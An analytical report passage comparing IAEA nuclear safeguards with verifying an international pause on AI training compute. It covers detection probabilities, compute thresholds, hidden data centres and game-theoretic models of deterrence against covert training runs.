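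Even that figure can be too optimistic. Inspectors sort material into strata, or groups of similar items, and usually plan for a thief who takes a whole significant quantity from one stratum. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues work through an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium in three strata, of which inspectors measure 137. The thief's best plan is to take about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. The inspectors would catch this 11.2% of the time. All of the enriched part comes from a single cylinder, and inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have only an 8.8% chance of picking it.

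### Undeclared sites

All of these calculations start from a list of items the country has declared. If a country builds a secret enrichment plant and feeds it unreported uranium, inspectors could check every container on the list and find nothing wrong.

Iraq did roughly this before 1991. It belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections while running a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) describes how the IAEA had until then read its mandate as covering only the facilities that countries agreed to have inspected. After Iraq, it began to take seriously the idea that a country might consent to inspections and still hide facilities. Roberts also looks at the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The IAEA appears to have formally met its timeliness goals in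 all four, but it detected only the one in North Korea.

Suppose a cheating country has a 20% chance of diverting declared material and an 80% chance of using a secret site. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the diversion and a 10% chance of finding the secret site, the overall detection probability is 26%. Raising the chance of catching the diversion to 99% would increase the overall probability to about 28%, while raising the chance of finding the secret site to 30% would increase it to 42%. A country that knows the original odds will prefer the secret site, which pushes the overall probability down towards 10%.

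In the 1990s the IAEA, which had mainly checked whether declarations were correct, also began trying to check whether they were complete. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it access to more information and more places, and by 2012 the protocol was in force in 115 countries. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces in enrichment plants and analyse the dust, which can show whether anyone has made highly enriched uranium there. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Cochran quotes, credits this technique with a dramatic improvement in detecting such production at declared plants. Small secret centrifuge plants remained hard to find, because they use little power and leak very little.

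Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has been moving to the state-level concept, which considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Analysts list the plausible routes to a bomb's worth of material. One route might be to divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium in a declared laboratory, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The IAEA then sets an objective for detecting each step and decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect. It can still express a target as a probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

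If a country has the Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency may then inspect declared plants less intensively. This conclusion covers far more than the sampling formula does, but it has no stated probability. The IAEA bases it on a judgment about reports, satellite images, samples and visits, and says that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

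Roberts warns that the looser method, which judges countries instead of facilities, could make verification more political than it already is. Member states also had enough questions about the concept in 2013 that the IAEA wrote a long clarification. The agency replied that the analysis of routes is technical and involves no guesses about intentions, and that it treats all countries with the same type of agreement alike. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a uniform procedure can still leave a lot to the judgment of analysts deciding whether a country has hidden something.

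### Are the goals too lax?

Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too large. The group estimates that a technically capable country could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium, and that even a country with little skill would need only 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb.

If he is right, the published detection probabilities are much too high for a theft large enough to make a bomb. In the store with 160 grams in each container, a country could take 1 kg by emptying only seven containers. The 45 checks that had a 90% chance of catching the theft of 8 kg would have about a 28% chance of catching this one, and inspectors would need about 280 checks to reach 90%. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as an approximate amount that allows for manufacturing losses, rather than as the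 least plutonium that can explode. This explains part of the eightfold gap, but hardly all of it.

Cochran also criticises the timeliness goals. He accepts the estimate that turning metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days, partly because Los Alamos took nine days or less to finish the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb, but he is puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. With a monthly check, a country could have the parts ready weeks before anyone noticed. Shortening the goal to match the conversion time would not solve the problem either, since the IAEA's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could begin. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient* similarly argues that early detection is not feasible in a country with ready access to nuclear explosives.

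The conversion times assume the worst case, in which the country has already built a hidden workshop and tested its designs. A country that still had to do this would take longer, and inspectors would have more chances to notice. The IAEA can therefore reasonably relax the timeliness goals for countries where it has looked for undeclared activity and found none. But if a country has already prepared everything, more frequent inspections would give the world a few more days at most.

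### Are the goals met?

Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid are the hardest to check. They have no sealed items to count, so inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what is still there. The difference is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

If the standard deviation of the error in a plant's annual plutonium balance is 8 kg, the IAEA would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 19 kg to keep false alarms at 1%. A real loss of 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about 9% of the time. Cochran puts the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput, or half to one significant quantity a year at a pilot plant and ten times as much at some commercial plants. He concludes that a country with a large plant could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without being detected.

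*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper by Miller, which found that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants, for both technical and political reasons. A study published by the NRC reached a more favorable conclusion. It found that a medium-sized plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year missed the goals for slow diversion but could meet them with extra design features. Plants several times larger would need further measures. Designing plants with inspection in mind therefore answers part of this criticism, although it does little for existing plants.

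The critics disagree about the IAEA's record at nuclear facilities in general. Roberts writes that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. Between 1987 and 2010, the amount of material under safeguards grew fivefold while the number of inspection days stayed about the same. But "rarely" is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's figures for 2000, which appear in *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank. Of the 276 facilities with material suitable for weapons, 88% fully met the goal for detecting a diverted significant quantity, and 85% fully met the timeliness goals.

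These percentages show how often inspectors completed the planned checks, not how often they would have detected a diversion. FDD notes that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion either. A camera may have failed or an inspector may have arrived late, and the IAEA investigates the cause and asks the country to fix the problem. FDD's main complaint is that outsiders can no longer see how often goals are missed or why. The annual report for 2000 analysed why goals had been missed, the 2010 report gave less detail, and the 2015 report had no figures on meeting the goals.

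### Could the numbers apply to compute?

The sampling formula would work for chips as well as for plutonium. Suppose a country declares 100,000 servers and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who checked 46 at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. If the country used only 50, inspectors would need to check about 4,500 for the same chance. Inspectors should therefore be able to find large violations at declared sites by checking a small number of servers, provided that they can recognise a server that is being used for a forbidden run.

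That condition is harder to meet with chips. A missing can of plutonium leaves a gap in the store, but a misused server stays in place and may be back on permitted work by the time the inspector arrives. If a check recognised forbidden training only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks for the same chance of detecting it. The closest nuclear case is the misuse of a declared plant, such as secretly making plutonium in a reactor that inspectors already visit. The IAEA has to work out how long evidence of the misuse would last and visit often enough to find it.

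The nuclear values do not transfer to compute. The significant quantities come from the physics of bombs, so the IAEA has been able to use 8 kg of plutonium for decades, even if Cochran is right that it is too much. A pause would need its own compute threshold, and somebody would have to keep lowering it because developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability. Conversion times have no obvious counterpart either, because a hidden training run can be stopped at any point before it ends.

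The IAEA chose its three detection probabilities to divide a limited number of inspections among many plants. The 90% level does not come from any property of plutonium, so there is no reason to think it is right for chips. The IAEA also calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable". A detection probability of 20% may be tolerable for one check among many in a country with little reason to cheat, but two rivals who each fear that the other is about to gain a permanent lead would probably want a much higher probability.

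No body appears to have set equivalent numbers for AI, and no agreement in force needs them. In the nuclear case, governments agreed on the wording before the numbers. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and the experts did not propose values for "significant" and "timely" until seven years later. The negotiators of a compute pause could likewise leave the numbers to a technical group, but they would still have to tell the group how much undetected cheating the parties could accept. No technical standard fixes that level even for nuclear material, where the IAEA's numbers are planning guidelines that people chose.

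## How large a hidden effort must be detectable

Verification of a compute pause must be able to detect a consequential violation, the smallest violation that would defeat the agreement's purpose or give the violator a decisive gain. The IAEA uses a fixed quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, but negotiators of a compute pause would have to derive the threshold from the training run they want to prevent. Depending on the run, it can be fewer than 200 chips or more than 100,000.

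### From a training run to a number of chips

Suppose the parties agree on the smallest run that must not take place in secret, and that it takes C operations. If each chip can perform at most s operations per second, the run achieves a fraction u of that speed, and the violator has t seconds, the number of chips needed is

N = C / (s × u × t).

The MIRI draft, for example, bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the speed of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. Chips run below this speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40% of it over a six-month run (15.8 million seconds), each H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations. The violator would then need about 160 H100s, which would have cost about $5 million in 2025. Nvidia's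 newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so about 70 of those would be enough.

The formula roughly matches a real training run. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to congressional testimony by the analyst Gregory Allen. That is about 640 chips working for six months. The formula also gives about 640 chips for the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1, which DeepSeek made from V3. The comparison is inexact because R1's total includes some later training.

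Allen's figure leaves out the experiments that DeepSeek ran beforehand. A covert project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs. If these took three times as much compute as the final run, the project would need four times as many chips. A violator who copied a published method could skip much of this work.

The assumption about how long the training run lasts matters most. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 160,000 H100s if it lasts six months, but only 8,000 if it lasts through a ten-year pause. Nobody would plan a ten-year run today, because chips fail, the model has to fit in the chips' memory, and better methods would make the result obsolete long before the run ended. But developers finish their runs within months partly because competitors would otherwise overtake them, and a state that cheats on a pause may have no competitors. Negotiators who assume six months could therefore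 overlook a smaller, slower project.

The treaty would also have to define "H100-equivalent." ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while MIRI's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk warns that peak speed does not account for memory or software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

### The thresholds in existing proposals

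*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. These four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts their limits on computing speed into H100s, and the last column uses the same assumptions as the example above.

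| Proposal | Bans runs above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Limits on computing speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 160 |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 1,600 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 | 160,000 |
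| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 | 160,000 |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its FLOP limit suggests, because a cluster running at its speed limit would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with less than ten months under *Keep the Future Human*.

A secret run just above the legal limit may not matter much. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, so a state would gain almost nothing from it today. The MIRI draft sets its limit this low partly because better algorithms will make small runs more dangerous. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be close to the present frontier. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP if each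 chip was only as fast as an H100, and more if the chips were newer. A government that mainly fears a rival secretly matching today's best models would therefore need to detect something like 160,000 H100-equivalents, while strictly enforcing the MIRI limit would mean detecting 160.

### What can stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each job, they look for the size of violation below which a method stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations get smaller.

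By one estimate, a hidden facility becomes hard to find below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A data center of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. The estimate comes mainly from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

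In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The number also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state is trying to hide one, they say, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They call facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents "mostly detectable" but give no probability.

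Brown's double bind requires every violation that matters to be too big to hide, so whether it holds depends on the compute threshold. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in six months. Without concealment, the double bind would therefore hold for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 10^24 or 10^25. With concealment, it is doubtful even for 10^27, because 100,000 hidden H100s could finish such a run in under ten months.

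A violator can also split the chips among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together could do the same training as one with 100,000. If this made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's classifier became reliable. The relevant quantity is therefore the total number of hidden chips across all sites.

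MIRI found the same weakness in its own draft. A violator could collect thousands of chips in clusters just below the 16-H100 registration line, link them over the internet, and deny everything if one was discovered. The draft already prohibited this, but the ban would have been hard to enforce. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unregistered cluster, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters. MIRI thinks such a run would take tens of thousands of clusters, and that some technician would eventually report it. That argument is good for a frontier run but much weaker for a run at the draft's own threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which ten unregistered clusters have enough raw speed to reach in six months. Slow connections would raise the number of clusters needed, but a few dozen would be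 much easier to keep secret than tens of thousands.

Instead of searching for buildings, inspectors could count chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP by counting alone, inspectors could lose track of at most about eight chips per million, or about 8,000 per million for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

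Current chip counts are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but is confident only to within an order of magnitude. Treaty inspectors would get better counts because they could demand sales records and visit sites, but at the start, their uncertainty about the total number of chips would still be larger than the number they were looking for.

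### Why the number shrinks

Because algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If that continued during a pause, a training run that takes 160,000 H100-equivalents today would need fewer than 10,000 in about two and a half years. By then, inspectors could probably miss a violation that they could probably have found at the start.

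A pause should slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and some agreements would restrict the research itself. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the same decline would take almost seven years. But AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve during a pause, so a treaty would need a way to revise its thresholds.

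More efficient chips make a run easier to hide because the same number of H100-equivalents needs less power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt has risen 1.34-fold a year for whole AI supercomputers, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 1.6-fold for chips. At those rates, an inconspicuous 10-megawatt building could hold 24,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years, up from 10,000. Meanwhile, the amount of compute that verification must be able to detect is falling.

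*Introducing Plan A* expects trustless agreements to end once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding the few computers needed. The essay favors finishing the necessary safety work within a couple of decades over trying to stop technical progress.

However, whoever has the most compute can also use the better algorithms, and so tends to keep the most capable models. This reassures a government that only wants to stay ahead, but it offers less protection during a pause, when the state that complies is not allowed to train with its larger supply of compute.

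### Training compute as a proxy

The formula assumes that a dangerous model must come from a large new training run. That was reasonable when most of the compute went into pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

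This weakens the proxy in two ways. First, a violator can start from a finished model, so the C in the formula is only the additional compute needed to improve it. Second, much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is inference. Separate groups of chips can do this with less communication than pre-training needs, and on a monitored site it may look like permitted use.

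The MIRI draft therefore has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the stages after pre-training. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to go unregistered, would take almost exactly six months to reach it. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, however much compute they take. A rule based on capability is closer to what the parties care about, but inspectors can't check compliance by counting chips.

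Compute used after training also matters, because a model can often give better answers if it works on a question for longer, and a state can run many copies at once. A fleet too small to train a frontier model may still be large enough to do dangerous work with an existing one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the annual fall in the price of inference at 98% per token. Prices are not the same as compute, but at that rate a workload that costs $1 million this year would cost $20,000 next year.

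*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments might have to monitor inference if the danger came from running existing models, and small models already run on laptops. In that case, no chip threshold would be low enough. The size of a consequential violation can be derived from a training run only while the danger still requires a large run. This is an argument for starting a pause before models that are dangerous to run exist, and for guarding the weights of any that already do.

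### What Plan A assumes about covert projects

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The upper end is as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has now.

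A small share can therefore be a large amount of compute. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. On the assumptions used above, these chips could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in six months, three times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. A treaty that defined a consequential violation as a fixed percentage of the world's chips would permit more cheating as the industry grew.

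Plan A can tolerate this because it lets legal AI development continue. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that even with 1.5% of the world's chips, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is also designed to get most of its progress from extra compute rather than better algorithms, since a covert project can learn algorithms from published research but can't get chips that way.

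The estimate depends heavily on that last policy. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after about five years the covert project could do work that would have needed 200 times as much compute at the start. At 1.5-fold a year, that would take about 13 years. This simple calculation leaves out the project's own discoveries and the compute it needs for experiments, among other things, but it shows how much of the margin comes from slowing algorithmic progress. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

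### Can a pause tolerate small violations?

Daley has good reason to doubt that the military standard from SALT suits AI. A state that has trained one model can run it on every chip it owns, whereas a hidden warhead is only one weapon. If the model is good enough at AI research, it can help build a better one, and a small lead may grow into a large one. Finding the chips afterwards would not undo the run, because the state could have copied the weights to a few drives. If this is right, a single run slightly beyond the frontier could be decisive, even if the other side already has many models.

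Plan A also treats AI that improves itself as a risk, but argues that compute limits how fast this can happen. A covert project needs chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers, as well as for the final training run. With a two-hundredth of the legal effort's compute, the project would fall further behind for years before it had any chance of leading.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months. This is some evidence against the claim that a project with little compute gains little. But Chinese companies had help from American chips, and it is easier to follow a leader who has already shown what works than to go first. The comparison shows that a moderate shortage of compute does little to hold back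 a follower, but it is weak evidence on whether a project with a 200-fold shortage, such as Plan A's covert project, could take the lead.

Plan A's argument is therefore plausible when the legal frontier keeps moving, as it does under Plan A, but it is much weaker for a strict pause. If every legal project stops, a hidden one with 100,000 chips could be the largest training effort in the world. Wiesner made the same argument about disarmament. The comparison is not exact, because a compliant state would still have its monitored chips and could resume training once it discovered the violation. How much that helps depends on whether it discovers the violation in time.

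How large a violation must be to matter also depends on how much of its lead a government is willing to lose. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. A government that took this view of a pause would regard any hidden training run as consequential, and no monitoring system can detect runs of every size.

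## How likely and how fast detection must be

Krass's two figures, 30% for a government that wants to deter cheating and 90% for one that wants assurance, were only illustrations, but analysts can calculate such figures once they decide what the parties stand to gain and lose. The deterrence threshold is the lowest detection probability at which a party expects to gain no more by cheating than by complying. The assurance target is the probability needed to keep the chance of successful cheating below a tolerated level, and it is usually much higher than the deterrence threshold.

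### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state is deciding whether to cheat on a pause that its rival is keeping. If it complies, it gets a payoff C. If it cheats and nobody finds out in time, it gets a larger payoff T. If the rival finds out, both sides go back to racing, which is worth R, less than C. With a detection probability of q, cheating is worth on average

qR + (1 − q)T.

Cheating pays no better than complying if this is at most C, which means that

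q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The probability of detection needed to deter a state from cheating is low when cheating would gain it little and a renewed race would be much worse for it than the pause. If the race would be nearly as good as the pause, the state has little to lose from being caught, and the required probability approaches 100%.

Cryptographers have a similar idea, the "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* considers such adversaries in protocols that let parties who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their data. Earlier protocols assumed either that everyone followed the rules or that cheaters would use any means available, and protection against such cheaters was too slow for practical use. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled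 copies of a program and the other opens one at random to check it, which exposes a corrupted copy half the time. With ten copies, the probability rises to 90%. They call this probability the deterrence factor, and stress that the guarantee does not rule out successful cheating.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centers, argues that a state that did not care about exposure could attack the monitoring equipment as often as it liked, but one that wants to look compliant cannot risk a single failed attempt. Inspectors can therefore check random samples instead of trying to make cheating impossible. In *Part III* of a report on tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give an example in which inspectors who test one chip in every thousand have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. Whether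 that chance would deter a state depends on what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

### Gan's model

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the threshold in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research.

If the follower secretly carries on, it takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes. The 12 months are the leader's response window, the time from the start of a violation until a response no longer helps. Gan assumes that the follower gains its strategic advantage as soon as it overtakes the leader.

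Gan calculates the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if they race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
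| Both comply (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats undetected (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The deterrence threshold is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The last row matters because the threat to resume racing must be believable. A country that discovers a violation gets 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it will race.

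Gan then works out how much monitoring this takes. During a violation, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32% in 12 months, m has to be 0.0319. At that rate, cheating would still not be worthwhile, even though a violation would continue for an average of 31 months before anyone found it, much longer than the 12-month window.

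Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Before that reduction, a country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement is possible at the start because 0.0319 is below that limit. At 0.0319 findings a month, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, compared with 1.0 in a race. Mutual racing also remains possible. The model shows when cooperation can hold, but does not predict that the countries will choose it.

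### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, though neither country may use it to advance. A country that starts cheating in month 18 therefore has eight times as much compute as it had at the start. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, the country can do research almost three times as fast, so it needs less time to close the same gap.

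| Month in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The detection threshold stays at 32% throughout, but inspectors have less and less time to reach it. After month 18.9 they have less than 6.89 months, so deterrence requires more than 0.0556 findings a month, the highest rate the countries will pay for. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but both countries would be better off racing than paying for the inspections required.

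A treaty with a fixed deadline for detection would have the same problem. Suppose it required inspectors to find violations within a year of their start, and the follower started cheating in month 12. If inspectors discovered the cheating ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Gan changes the assumptions to see how the date moves.

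| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to answer a leader's breakout also shrinks | 12.4 |
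| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

With cheap monitoring, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose if the pause ends.

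Gan says the inputs are illustrative. No evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Different inputs can change the results completely. For example, Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race that begins at the start of the pause. If governments believed that, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to race would be empty and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. A race would be safe enough to make the threat credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. If the risks were much milder, cooperation would be worth so little that it could hold only until month 0.1.

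The assumption that overtaking is decisive matters as much. In the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's cheating would therefore not be decisive if all that mattered were reaching that milestone first.

Two features of the model also fit a compute pause poorly. First, Gan's follower secretly runs its whole normal research programme, whereas a project hidden from inspectors would have far fewer chips. By the model's square-root rule, a project with a hundredth of the compute would do research a tenth as fast, which would lengthen the window. Second, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. A treaty that stopped the production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, could slow the shrinking considerably, although better algorithms would speed it up again.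 Month 18.9 is therefore no guide to how long a real pause could last. The result more likely to hold for a real pause is that a detection standard good enough at signing may not be good enough two years later.

Covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal began after AI had automated coding, according to a reply on behalf of Plan A's authors in the discussion under *additional research for plan a*. The authors are fairly comfortable with starting a year before that point, as in their scenario, and would prefer to start earlier.

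### Deterrence and assurance

At Gan's threshold, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, because the threshold is only high enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that wants to be confident that cheating would fail needs a higher detection probability.

Under Gan's formula, keeping the chance of missing a violation for w months below β requires at least ln(1/β) / w findings a month. The following figures apply the formula but are not in his paper. A 90% chance of detection within 12 months requires ln(10) / 12, or 0.19 findings a month. That is about 3.5 times the 0.0556 a month that is the most either country would pay for at the start of the pause. That lower rate gives a 49% chance of detection within 12 months, and by month 24 the most they would pay for gives only 27%. Monitoring costs would have to fall by about 70% for a 90% chance to be affordable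 even at the start.

In Gan's model, a pause that deters cheating is therefore feasible, but one with 90% assurance is not. This result depends on a monitoring cost he invented, so it does not show that real governments would refuse to pay for that assurance. They might spend a great deal if they feared a catastrophe or a permanent loss of power.

The time available for detection matters about as much as the probability of detection. The next table, which also does not come from Gan, gives the chance of detection that inspectors would need each month.

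| Time available for detection | To reach 32% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% a month | 17.5% a month |
| 6 months | 6.2% a month | 31.9% a month |
| 3 months | 12.0% a month | 53.6% a month |

The time available for detection is the response window minus the time a government needs to become convinced, decide and act. If a training run takes six months and the government needs three, inspectors have three months. Nitze and Krass shared the standard of detection in time to respond, but it doesn't set the length of either period, so two governments could accept it and still need very different monitoring systems.

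The length of the detection window also depends on the planned response. If a government intends to stop the training run, by demanding access or disabling the data center, it has to act before the run ends. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that finding a run after the violator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He recommends monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. If the government instead intends to resume its own training, a late discovery may still be useful, as long as the violator is not yet too far ahead. Gan models this second response, which is why his window can be longer than a training run.

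### A target from tolerated risk

Instead of aiming for a round figure such as 90%, a government could start from the risk it is willing to accept, using a simple formula that does not come from Gan:

added risk = chance of an attempt × chance of a miss × added catastrophe risk if the attempt succeeds.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will try to cheat during the pause, and a successful attempt would raise the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points. To keep the added risk to 0.1 percentage points, the miss rate can be at most 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 2.5%, so inspectors would need at least a 97.5% chance of detecting the violation in time. If the chance of an attempt is only 1%, the miss rate can be as high as 25%.

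| Chance of an attempt | Added catastrophe risk if it succeeds | Tolerated added risk | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 0.1% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 40 points | 0.1% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 points | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 40 points | 1% | 75% |

All of these inputs are invented, and reasonable people could disagree about each by a factor of ten. The 10 points in the third row are the difference between Gan's figures for catastrophe risk when one country advances and when neither does. The target in that row is 90% only because of the other two numbers in the row.

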